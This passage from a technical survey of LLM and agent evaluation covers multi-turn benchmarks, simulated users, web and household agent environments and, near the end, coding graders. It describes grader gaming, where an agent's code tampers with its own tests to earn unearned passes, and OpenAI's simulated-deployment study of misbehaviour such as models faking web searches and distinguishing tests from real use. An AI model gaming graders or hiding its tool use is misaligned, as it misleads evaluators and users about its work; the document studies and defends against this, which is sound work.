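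Every model did worse when the instructions were split across several messages, by 39% on average. Laban and colleagues describe this in their introduction as a fall from 90% to 65%, but the scores in their results table average about 66% for the complete instructions and 40% for the split ones, which fits the 39% figure better. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording accounts for little of the drop.

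To find out whether the models had become less able or only less consistent, Laban and colleagues looked at the spread of scores over ten runs of the same task. They define aptitude $A$ as the 90th percentile of the scores, and unreliability $U$ as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

$$A = S_{90}, \qquad U = S_{90} - S_{10}$$

Splitting the instructions reduced aptitude by 16% and increased unreliability by 112%. GPT-4.1's score in good runs (90th percentile) fell from 82 to 71, while its score in bad runs (10th percentile) fell from 68 to 24.

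Laban and colleagues trace the failures mainly to models that answer too early, guessing the missing details and then relying on their own wrong attempts when the real details arrive. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn recovered some of the lost performance. Warning the models that the conversation might have several turns raised performance by only about one percentage point.

This design keeps the original reference answers and scorers, so an evaluator can withhold the answers as easily as in the single-turn version. The inputs are harder to protect because the simulated user must be able to read them and because their order and wording depend on the model's replies, though their content is fixed. Publishing the later pieces as a cache would fail for the same reason as with QuAC.

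Splitting a public task doesn't remove contamination. The split tasks come from benchmarks that include HumanEval and GSM8K, and a model that has memorised a problem may recognise it from the first piece and answer before seeing the rest. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that a model can get credit for such an early answer. This would raise its score on the split version and make the drop from the unsplit version look smaller than it is.

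The simulated user reliably followed its instructions. In a manual review of several hundred conversations, Laban and colleagues found errors in fewer than 5%, including mistakes by the classifier and the program that extracts answers. They regard the test as a controlled way to study models, not a realistic picture of users, and expect models to be even less reliable with real people, who may misunderstand a term or give up.

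### Users who change their minds

In Laban's test, the user's goal never changes. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) add users who correct a detail or move on to a related task. If the goal changes, the original reference answer might no longer apply, so they build each conversation backwards from the original task. For example, if that task is to book a table in Brooklyn, the user might first ask for a restaurant recommendation, then for a table elsewhere in New York, and finally for the table in Brooklyn. Because every conversation ends with the original task, the original scorer can mark the final answer.

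In the main experiment, rules generate the user's messages. Each message contains only the new information, introduced by a stock phrase such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". The messages don't depend on the model's replies, so the test is static even though the user seems to change course. The evaluator can write and check every message beforehand, without the risk of a simulated user making mistakes. But the scripted user can't answer a clarifying question. Tack and colleagues also provide a version in which a language model adapts the wording to the tested model's previous reply.

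The table shows GPT 5.5's accuracy in percent when it received the whole task at once, and after two changes of each kind.

| Benchmark | Whole task at once | Details added | Details corrected | Task switched | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 99.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 80.5 |
| BIRD-SQL (database queries) | 80.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| BrowseComp+ (search) | 65.0 | 46.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 57.0 |
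| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 86.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |

Switching tasks affected GPT 5.5's performance in mathematics, but adding or correcting details barely did. The pattern is less clear elsewhere. On BrowseComp+, adding details hurt performance more than all six changes together. This may be partly chance, because the sample had only 100 questions. The SWE-bench sample had 50 tasks, so a difference of six points is three tasks.

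Some of the largest drops probably come from the test's limits on tool use. GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero on SWE-bench after six changes. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up their 100 tool calls per turn. The researchers had raised the limit to 200 for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which scored 72% and 76%.

The models have trouble both working out what the user wants and acting on it. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current request in the mathematics conversations, it was right 96% of the time after two corrections but 82% after two task switches. In BIRD-SQL conversations with task switches, restating the full current request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored when it got the whole task at once.

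Even a change that the user decides against can lower a model's score. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), scores were 5.55 points lower than in the original conversations when the user accepted a change to the task, and 8.06 points lower when the user rejected the change and kept the original requirement.

### How well simulated users stand in for people

A test with a scripted or simulated user can be repeated thousands of times, but the results may not carry over to people. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) studied this by giving 396 MMLU questions to people, who could ask a chatbot for help in their own words. The resulting dataset has 7,336 conversations with GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

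Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, where the user copies the question almost exactly, the model answers and the user submits that answer. Users often asked something related but left out necessary information. They also noticed some of the models' mistakes, especially Llama's.

As a result, the difference between the models shrank. GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama when both answered the questions alone. Its lead fell to 9 points when people could consult the chatbot immediately, and to 5 points when they had to try the question themselves first.

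Chang and colleagues then had GPT-4o play the user and measured how well the simulated conversations predicted people's accuracy on each question. The table shows the correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

| Method of prediction | Chatbot: GPT-4o | Chatbot: Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Give the chatbot the whole question, with no user | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, no extra training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
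| Simulated user, trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Without extra training, the simulated user predicted people's results worse than a test with no user. It rarely reproduced human mistakes, so it overestimated how often people would get the right answer. Training it on conversations about 237 other questions improved its predictions considerably, although for Llama the trained simulator predicted results only slightly better than the test with no user.

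Simulated users have a larger role in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays a customer with a particular goal, such as returning an order. The agent talks to the customer, follows the company's rules and uses tools to change a database. The scorer checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. In this kind of test, the choice of simulated customer affects the agent's score.

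*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o completed 67.0% of the shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A newer model may be better at playing a customer, but it may also have seen the benchmark in training, and the study could not separate the two explanations. Evaluators therefore have to consider contamination of the simulated user as well as of the model under test.

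They also asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty, from 0% to 100% success over five runs with a simulated customer. American participants succeeded 45.2% of the time, a little below the 50% average for the simulated runs, but the differences at particular levels were larger. People succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks on which the simulated customer always failed, and in 39.0% at the level where it succeeded 60% of the time.

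Part of this pattern may come from sorting tasks by the results of only five runs. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about 33% of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), so the hardest group probably included some tasks that the agent had failed by chance. This problem doesn't affect the differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a single simulated customer can't match both figures.

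*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on all 165 tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models acting as users, up to 77.8% of the time.

The simulated customers tended to give every relevant detail at once and rarely complained. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulated user scored 76.0. Adding these findings to one simulated user's prompt lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6, because some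 behaviours became less realistic as others improved.

People also disagreed with τ-bench's scorer. They rated 70.6% of the failing conversations successful, and 33% of the passing ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. The scorer can't distinguish a correct refusal from a completed task. But people may be wrong too, since a customer can't see the database and may believe an agent that falsely claims to have changed an order.

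If simulated customers raised every agent's score by the same amount, the ranking would still be correct. Neither τ-bench study shows whether they do, because each tested mainly one agent with both people and simulated users. The shrinking difference between models in ChatBench is a reason to doubt that they do. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check the ranking that a leaderboard is meant to provide. This would cost far less than testing everything with people.

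### Regenerating only the last reply

Another approach uses real conversations and doesn't require simulating the user's next message. The evaluator deletes everything after one of the user's messages and has a new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI uses this method to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying information removed.

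If $D_Y$ is the collection of conversation openings from an older model $Y$, and $X$ is the new model, the procedure is

$$h \sim D_Y, \qquad r \sim X(\cdot \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is everything up to the chosen user message, and $r$ is the new reply. The user's messages and the older model's replies are fixed, so this is a static test like the standard version of QuAC. But the earlier turns contain ordinary replies rather than reference answers, and there is no answer key. Another language model checks each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools it used.

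The method was good at predicting large changes. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts were correct in seven. But for GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model was about as accurate overall.

Williams and colleagues also measured the effect of using another model's history. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations begun with GPT-5.2 and conversations begun with GPT-5.4, then compared the rates of misbehaviour. They estimate that if everything else had matched real use, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Differences between the test software and the real product caused larger errors. The largest was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while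 acting as if it had searched the web. The test predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

A major advantage of the simulated conversations is that they don't look like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.12% of them as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real conversations. For conventional benchmarks the figure was at least 98.9%.

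Regenerating one reply can show how a model responds to a situation that users have already created, but not whether the model would have avoided that situation or how the user would have reacted to the new reply. It therefore can't replace τ-bench as a test of whether an agent completes a task. Williams and colleagues say that simulating further turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments, but they were estimating rates of misbehaviour, not success over a whole conversation. A sample of one million conversations will also probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

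Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. OpenAI notes that people who agreed to share their chats may not have shared the more sensitive ones, and that the use of AI has changed since then. Public conversations can also enter training data, although they contain no reference answers for a model to memorise.

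The method is harder to use when the new reply includes tool calls, because each result affects the next action. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding conversations from OpenAI's employees, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A model asked to pick the real conversation from a real and simulated pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulator lacked these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

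## Web and household agents whose actions change what they see

An agent on a website or in a simulated house gets its next input from a program, whereas a model in a conversation gets it from a person or a simulated user. An evaluator can publish the environment's program, which makes the environment easier to reproduce than a human partner, but the evaluator still can't list the agent's inputs in advance.

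### A purchase in WebShop

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online shop built from about 1.18 million real Amazon products. The agent reads a customer's instruction, searches the shop, opens products, chooses options such as size and colour, and buys one item. In one task, the customer wants white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, that are easy to install. The table shows how a person completed this task in eight actions.

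| Step | Action | Next input | Same for every agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | The instruction and an empty search page | yes |
| 1 | Search "66 inches in width and 66 inches in height white shades" | Results for that query | no |
| 2 | Open a product by CALYX | Its product page | no |
| 3 | Go back to search | The empty search page again | no, only for agents that go back |
| 4 | Search "66 x 66 blackout shades" | Results for the new query | no |
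| 5 | Open a product by Milin | Its product page | no |
| 6 | Choose the size | The page with the size selected | no |
| 7 | Choose white, cordless blackout | The page with both options selected | no |
| 8 | Buy | The run ends with a reward of 1.0 | no |

The person changed the query at step 4 because product descriptions often abbreviate words like "inches" and "width". A model with the same instruction searched once, opened a different product and bought it without choosing any options. It got a reward of 0.2 and never opened either of the product pages in the table.

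The reward depends on how many requirements the purchase meets:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{a + o + p}{A + O + 1}$$

The instruction lists $A$ attributes and $O$ options, and the purchased product matches $a$ and $o$ of these, respectively. $p$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product. Another customer wants waterproof sneakers with soft soles, in black and blue, for under $90. A waterproof red pair with hard soles for $80 would earn a reward of $(1 + 0 + 1)/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5$.

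The formula does not include how the agent found the product. WebShop therefore has feedback dependence but no grading dependence, and an evaluator can decide what counts as correct before any agent starts.

### A mug in ALFWorld

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned household tasks from a robot simulator into text games. The program stores each room as a list of facts, such as "the mug is in the microwave" and "the microwave is closed", and commands change these facts. In the following invented task, which uses the game's commands and forms of reply, the agent has to put a hot mug in a cabinet.

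| Action | Next input | Change in the stored facts |
|---|---|---|
| none | The task and a list of the kitchen's furniture | none |
| Go to the microwave | The microwave is closed | The agent is at the microwave |
| Open the microwave | There is a mug inside | The microwave is open |
| Take the mug | The agent has picked up the mug | The agent is holding the mug |
| Heat the mug | The agent has heated the mug | The mug is hot |
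| Go to the cabinet | The cabinet is open | The agent is at the cabinet |
| Put the mug in the cabinet | The mug is in the cabinet | The mug is in the cabinet, which completes the task |

Only the first input is the same for every agent. In a household task, a mug may be in the microwave from the start, but an agent that searches the drawers first will read about cutlery instead. Opening the microwave reveals the mug and leaves the door open for the rest of the run.

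### Why an evaluator can't store every input

*Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives its ALFWorld agent ten kinds of command, including "go to", "open" and "heat". Even if each command applied to only one object, eight steps would allow $10^8$, or 100 million, different sequences. Storing the reply after every step of every sequence would take

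$$10 + 10^2 + \dots + 10^8 = 111{,}111{,}110$$

replies for a single task. At 20 tokens per reply, key-value caches from LLaMA-2 7B would fill more than a million gigabytes. In WebShop even the first step has no fixed number of choices, because the agent can type anything into the search box.

Many sequences lead to the same state, however. Suppose a kitchen has ten cabinets and the agent opens or closes one of them at each step. Eight steps still allow 100 million sequences, but ten doors have only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible arrangements. In the WebShop run, step 3 returned the person to the page where they had started. An evaluator can therefore release the starting state $s_0$ and a program that computes each input when an agent needs it:

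$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = O(s_{t+1})$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's action, $T$ contains the rules that change the state, and $O$ turns the new state into the text the agent reads. WebShop's rules and search engine are deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same pages.

This solution works for text but not for key-value caches, which depend on everything the model has read so far. An agent that returns to the search page has read more than one that has just started, so its cache is different. Prompts can also differ even when they omit the full history. The ALFWorld prompt in *TrajEvolve* (2026) includes the step number and the most recent actions and observations, so the same closed microwave produces different prompts at steps 2 and 9. Al-Lawati and colleagues list WebShop and ALFWorld as doubtful cases for their format, and the doubt is justified for inputs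 after the first.

### What a released program exposes

The program has to contain the facts that the agent is supposed to discover, and usually the reward function too. Yao and colleagues measured how much this information helps. A simple shopping program that searched for the instruction's exact words and bought the first result succeeded on 9.6% of tasks. A version that made the same searches but had access to the hidden attributes and the reward function could try every result with every combination of options, and it succeeded on 85.4%. Human experts succeeded on 59.6%. Trying every combination took hundreds or thousands of steps per task, so it isn't a realistic way to shop, but a developer could use it to produce successful runs for training.

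ALFWorld makes this even easier, because Shridhar and colleagues wrote a rule-based expert that breaks each task into subgoals and carries them out. *ReAct* (2022), which introduced a widely used way of alternating reasoning and actions, also prints the text of successful runs from both environments in its appendix, where web scrapers can find them.

A model can train in these environments without cheating. WebShop sets aside 10,587 instructions for training and 500 for testing, and *TrajEvolve* uses both environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The evaluator only has to protect the test tasks. Yao and colleagues built WebShop's website separately from the instructions and rewards, so an evaluator could publish the website with the training tasks and keep the test instructions and their reward function on a server. The server would send a page in response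 to each action and a reward at the end.

Testers could still record every instruction and page they received. With unlimited attempts, they could also keep buying products until the reward reached 1, so the server would need to limit attempts, like the limits that protect hidden labels.

### Scoring single steps along a recorded path

Evaluators can't release a program for most real websites, and testing on the live web is expensive. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and the ten best results listed in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) cost between $171 and $1,610 each. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 36.7% of the tasks for $246 with one agent program and 40.0% for $1,577 with another.

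A common substitute is a recording of a person doing the task. At each step, the model receives the person's screen and earlier actions, and the scorer checks whether it chooses the same next action as the person. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes this format for phone apps. The format resembles the standard QuAC test, with screens in place of questions. All inputs are fixed, so an evaluator can withhold the reference actions as easily as any other labels.

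The format penalises valid alternatives. If an agent began the blackout-shades task by searching for "66 x 66 blackout shades", it would save three steps, but the scorer would mark the search wrong because the person searched for something else first. The format also hides compounding errors, because each step starts from the person's correct history. An agent that chooses a workable action 90% of the time and can't recover from mistakes has only a $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ chance of completing a ten-step task.

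Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, combine these problems in a lower bound on live success:

$$J \geq 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta)$$

$J$ is the probability that the agent completes the task live, $H$ is the number of steps, and $M$ is the share of recorded steps where the agent matches the person. $\eta$ is the share of steps where the agent chooses a valid action that the person didn't take. $C$ measures how much more often some screen appears in the agent's runs than in the recordings, and is 1 if every screen appears as often in the runs as in the recordings.

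If an agent matches 90% of the recorded steps in a ten-step task and $C = 1$, the bound guarantees nothing when all the choices that differ from the recording are wrong. If half of those choices are valid, it guarantees 50% success, but doubling $C$ removes that guarantee. Agents with the same step score can therefore have very different live results. The bound also holds only if the agent never reaches a screen missing from the recordings, which is unlikely on a real website.

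Yang and colleagues tested 13 models on a corrected set of recorded steps from Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks, and on live tasks from Online-Mind2Web. The table shows six of them, with their ranks among the 13 in brackets. The GPT models used UGround, a separate model that locates where to click.

| Model | Recorded steps matched | Live tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Libra-8B | 50.5% (1st) | 28.0% (3rd) |
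| Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.6% (3rd) | 26.8% (4th) |
| GPT-5 | 47.0% (4th) | 29.7% (joint 1st) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.9% (6th) | 13.5% (12th) |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1% (10th) | 29.7% (joint 1st) |
| GPT-4o | 36.2% (11th) | 24.3% (7th) |

The rank correlation over all 13 models is about 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order. Some of the changes in rank may be due to chance or to differences between the tasks, since a quarter of the live tasks are new. The live scores also average the verdicts of two language models, which often differed. One passed GPT-4.1 on 22.7% of tasks and the other on 36.7%. But both ranked GPT-4.1 well above Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which had scored higher on the recorded steps.

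In *UI-S1*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with phone apps. AgentCPM-GUI-8B matched 69.2% of recorded steps and OS-Genesis-7B matched 44.4%. On AndroidWorld, where agents operate working apps, the two models completed 16.4% and 17.4% of 116 tasks, a difference of about one task. Across the models compared, step scores accounted for 47% of the variation in live success.

Lu and colleagues propose keeping the model's own actions and reasoning in the history and ending the run at the first action that differs from the recording. The resulting score accounted for 93% of the variation in live success and requires only stored screens. They used the same idea to train their own model, so results from models trained in other ways would be a stronger test of the score.

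Ending the run at the first mismatch still penalises valid alternatives and gives an agent no chance to recover. *UItron* (2025) reports that the same models consistently did better in live environments than on recorded tasks, and attributes this to the freedom to explore and correct mistakes. *ElderBench* (2026) reduces the problem by recording several successful runs and merging equivalent screens into a graph. An agent can then switch from one person's path to another's, but it gets no credit for a path nobody recorded.

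### Frozen copies of websites

Recorded pages also go out of date. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 Mind2Web tasks in *An Illusion of Progress?* and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference paths. A saved page can still be used as a test, but the website it shows may no longer exist. Agents also can't explore beyond the reference path, because Mind2Web saved only parts of each site.

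WebShop and WebArena let the agent explore working copies of websites. WebArena includes a shop, a forum and a site for sharing code. Xue and colleagues point out that full copies of modern websites are hard to build, so these tests cover few sites.

There is some evidence that working copies preserve rankings. Yao and colleagues ran three shopping agents on the real Amazon and eBay with 100 instructions and without further training. Their average scores put them in the same order on all three sites:

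| Agent | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the first search result | 45.6 | 45.8 | 31.7 |
| Imitates human shoppers | 59.9 | 61.5 | 58.2 |
| Imitates human shoppers, then learns from rewards | 62.4 | 65.9 | 62.3 |

Three agents are too few to say much about a leaderboard, especially when one is far weaker than the others. Yang and colleagues tested eleven single-model agents on both Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, and WebArena-Lite-v2, which uses local copies of websites. The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.88, with GUI-Libra-8B and GUI-Libra-4B first and second in both. Qwen3-VL-4B rose from ninth on the copies to sixth on live sites, while ScaleCUA-3B fell from sixth to ninth.

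This is much higher than the 0.57 for recorded steps, but the two figures cover different models. For the eight models that took all three tests, the rank correlation with the live results is about the same for the site copies (0.93) and the recorded steps (0.90). All eight are Qwen models or further-trained versions of them. They don't include GPT-4.1, GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the three models whose ranks on recorded steps were furthest from their live ranks. These results don't show whether working copies preserve rankings better than recorded steps.

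Using live websites doesn't guarantee a good test either. Xue and colleagues tried a simple agent that made one Google search and opened a result. It solved 51% of a sample of tasks from WebVoyager, an earlier live benchmark, and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

### Fixed collections for search and simulated tools

For research questions, an evaluator can replace the web with a fixed set of documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) does this for BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions that originally required live search. *CORE* (2026) reports that BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions and 100,195 documents. The collection includes documents that people have verified as supporting the answers and others that look relevant but don't help. Every model searches the same material, so changes in the web between tests can't cause differences in their scores.

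However, the evaluator built the collection around the questions, with only about 121 documents per question. *CORE* also uses a version with 553 million documents from an independently built web collection, about 5,500 times as many as in the first collection, so finding the right document should be harder. But this version drops any question unless the collection supports every step of its answer.

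Models may rank differently on the live web than on either collection. A model good at wording queries for a commercial search engine, or at judging whether a page is out of date, may gain nothing from these skills in a fixed collection. Zhu and colleagues recommend fixed conditions for comparing models, but point out that such conditions don't test robustness. Testing it would require running the same agents under several conditions, such as the live web and snapshots from different dates.

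Tools that look up weather or flights have the same problem as websites. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) notes that their interfaces change so often that many tools in earlier benchmarks stopped working, and that most tool benchmarks therefore use simulated ones. *StableToolBench* (2024) combines stored and simulated replies:

1. The server looks for a stored reply to the same tool with the same arguments.
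2. If there is none, it calls the real tool.
3. If the real tool is unavailable, a language model invents a reply.
4. The server saves the new reply for later calls.

The method favours agents whose calls resemble earlier ones. If the server has stored a weather report for "Paris", an agent that requests one for "Paris, France" may still get an invented report. If the server saves that invented report, later agents that make the same call will get it too. The environment therefore depends partly on which agents used it first, unless the evaluator freezes the stored replies before a comparison.

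*Notation Matters* (2026) tests agents on StableToolBench with more than 7,000 tools, using only tasks that the current server is known to support. This restriction makes failures easier to interpret but leaves out tasks for which the simulated tools are inadequate.

*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) trains a model to imitate the tools, using 110,700 samples of stored tool data with 200 held back for testing. It compares agents' pass rates with real and imitated tools. Similar average pass rates would not show that rankings are preserved, because one agent's gain could offset another's loss.

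### Choosing an observation and altering the world

Stored replies work much better when an agent's actions can't change anything. *BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) has 532 tasks, 89 of them for testing, built from sensor records of real buildings. The agent's tools can look up a sensor, read a measurement, calculate an average or check for gaps in the data, but they can't open a valve or edit a record.

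In one task, the user asks for an air-pressure reading without giving the time, so the agent has to ask for it. The reading at 07:03:23.640 is 12.9457. The user then asks for the reading nearest to 07:03, which is the same one, taken 23.64 seconds after that time. Finally, the agent has to check that week's data and decide whether the reading is good enough to report.

The agent's questions and tool calls decide what it sees. But if $D$ is the fixed set of records, the reply to a tool call depends only on that call:

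$$x_{t+1} = f(D, a_t)$$

If each reply depends only on the call, an evaluator with ten possible calls needs to store ten replies, however many steps the agent takes. In ALFWorld the reply also depends on the current state, so the agent can take the mug only while the microwave is open. The simulated user in BTS-AgentBench has a small changing state, but tool calls don't affect it. The user reveals the time only after a suitable question and then moves through a fixed list of requests.

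Searching a fixed document collection is also read-only. WebShop is nearly read-only, because an agent's actions change only its own place in the shop and the options it has selected, until the purchase ends the run. In τ-bench, cancelling a customer's order changes the database. The evaluator has to restore such an environment to its original state before each run. An early mistake there can also make the task impossible, whereas a mistaken lookup in BTS-AgentBench only wastes a step.

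Because the records never change, Kim and Lee could rebuild all the released tasks and reference answers byte for byte from saved inputs. They can also rescore any stored run without calling the model again. A new run may still differ from a stored one. Zhu and colleagues note that the same model weights can produce different outputs in different software, and one changed tool call can alter the rest of a run.

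Stored runs reveal errors that can't be seen in the final answers. Of 216 failed runs, 123 had passed the final-answer check. Some agents had used the wrong sensor or skipped a required step. People may not notice these failures. In a sample of 31 failed runs, two reviewers both considered 30 of the visible answers acceptable. The scorer is therefore stricter than a reader of the conversation, and its results are useful only to someone who cares how the agent reached its answer.

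Even with exact replay, a ranking on one set of tasks may not hold on another. Kim and Lee ran a GPT, an Opus and a Gemini model three times on each test task. The GPT model passed all three runs on 76 of the 89 building tasks, Opus on 67 and Gemini on 35. On 41 tasks from a district heating system, Gemini came first with 30, followed by GPT with 27 and Opus with 26. The heating set is small enough that chance could explain its order, but Gemini's last place on the building tasks is secure. It would still have come last if it had passed all 19 of the tasks that blocked or unverified runs left unresolved.

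Anyone with the public records and the program can rebuild the reference answers along with the tasks, which makes the answers harder to keep secret. But Kim and Lee designed the program to run locally, so a building's owner can apply it to private records and keep the sensor data and answers secret even though the method is public.

### What static tests can still measure

Xuan and colleagues recommend interactive evaluation where interaction is part of the ability being measured, but they don't want every test to become an expensive simulation. Many agent tasks depend on abilities that a single question can test. One question could describe four tools and ask which cancels an order, and another could ask for a plan to heat a mug and put it away. All the methods for protecting fixed questions and short answers work for these tests.

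Failing a question about which tool to use can be informative, but only if the question has one correct answer. An agent that can't identify the right tool is unlikely to complete the task. GPT-4.1 ranked tenth on recorded steps but joint first on live websites, so a low score for matching one person's actions doesn't show that an agent lacks the necessary skills.

Static scores are more useful for agents that behave like the people in the recordings. Yang and colleagues compared step scores with live success on phone tasks for intermediate versions of their models. The correlation was 0.89 when training penalised the models for drifting from the behaviour they had first learned from recorded runs, and 0.63 without that penalty.

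A static test supplies the correct history at every step, so a high score doesn't show whether an agent would notice its own mistake, recover from it or make it worse. The person shopping for blackout shades opened the wrong product, then went back and found better search terms, a kind of recovery that static tests leave out.

An experiment with ALFWorld suggests that these skills matter. Shridhar and colleagues trained one agent on recorded expert runs and an otherwise identical agent through interaction, with the expert supplying the correct action in situations the agent reached. Both agents had the same number of training runs and were then tested in the robot simulator. The agent trained on recordings completed 6% of tasks in familiar rooms and 5% in new ones, compared with 19% and 10% for the agent trained through interaction.

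## Coding agents graded by a separate trusted program

Measuring whether an agent recovers from its own mistakes requires an interactive test, whose inputs the evaluator can't fix in advance. But many coding tasks end with a set of files, and the evaluator can keep the reference answers separate from those files however the agent produced them. Houlamy and colleagues built a framework called SplitBench to do this, and in November 2026 they reported converting most of two existing benchmarks to it.

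The first is Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 tasks include compiling code, training models and configuring systems. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated set of files and programs that the agent works in), tests and a reference solution. The second is DeepSWE v1.1, which has 113 longer engineering tasks in software repositories. Both use Harbor, the format whose catalogue sorts benchmarks by how much they depend on interaction.

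### Grading that runs the agent's code

When a scorer runs an agent's code to test it, the code can change files and write messages. If the code runs alongside the tests, it can interfere with its own grading, and the scorer may record a pass for work the agent didn't do.

Hamin and Edelman call this grader gaming, in contrast to solution contamination, where the model finds the answer. They count a solution as cheating if it uses a gap between what the task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it. The model's intentions don't matter, because the score is misleading either way. They also say such gaps make comparisons unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions.

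An AI-assisted search of old test transcripts found that grader gaming had produced a pass in at least 0.2% of runs on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test. Even a few percent can matter on a leaderboard, since only 0.6 percentage points separated the two best models when Terminal-Bench 3.0 was released.

One remedy is to copy the finished work to a second container and run the tests there, so that programs the agent left running in the first container can't affect the tests. Harbor (2026) has offered this option since May, and DeepSWE uses it. But the agent's code still runs next to the tests in the second container, which also produces the verdict. Houlamy and colleagues cite a project that used a clean second container and repeatedly strengthened its grading program. The strongest attacker that could read the grading program still succeeded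 in 63% of its attempts.

SplitBench therefore makes two cuts. It separates the agent's work from the tests, and it separates running the tests from judging their results.

### One task from start to finish

ABS is a small scripting language. One DeepSWE task asks the agent to let its slices take a step, as they can in Python. The expression `"abcdef"[::2]` should then select every second letter and return "ace", and `[0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5][::-1]` should return the list in reverse. SplitBench grades the task in five stages:

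1. The agent edits the source code of the ABS interpreter, the program that runs the language. It can try out expressions as it works, but these trials don't count towards the grade.
2. The agent's container stops, and SplitBench collects the files that the agent changed. It looks only in the interpreter's repository and leaves out test files and compiled files.
3. SplitBench copies the changed files onto a fresh copy of the original container and builds the interpreter there.
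4. The scorer, which runs elsewhere, sends the test expressions to the fresh container. A small helper program runs each one through the new interpreter and returns the result without judging it.
5. SplitBench checks that the returned data has the expected form and size. The scorer then compares each result with the reference answer.

In the original benchmark, a single test file does most of this work. The table shows where SplitBench moves its parts.

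| Part of the test | Original grader | SplitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Input, such as `"abcdef"[::2]` | In the container that runs the agent's code | Kept by the scorer and sent to the container for the test |
| Reference answer, "ace" | In the container that runs the agent's code | Kept by the scorer and never sent |
| Comparison of the two | In the container that runs the agent's code | Done by the scorer |

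Even if the agent's code took over the whole fresh container, it would not find "ace" there. Falsely reporting that every test had passed would not work either, because the scorer checks the returned values. To pass, the code has to return correct values for expressions it first receives during grading, which requires solving the task if the tests are thorough.

Let $c$ be the files the agent changed, $u_j$ a test input and $a_j$ its reference answer. $R$ runs the program and $J$ compares the result with the answer:

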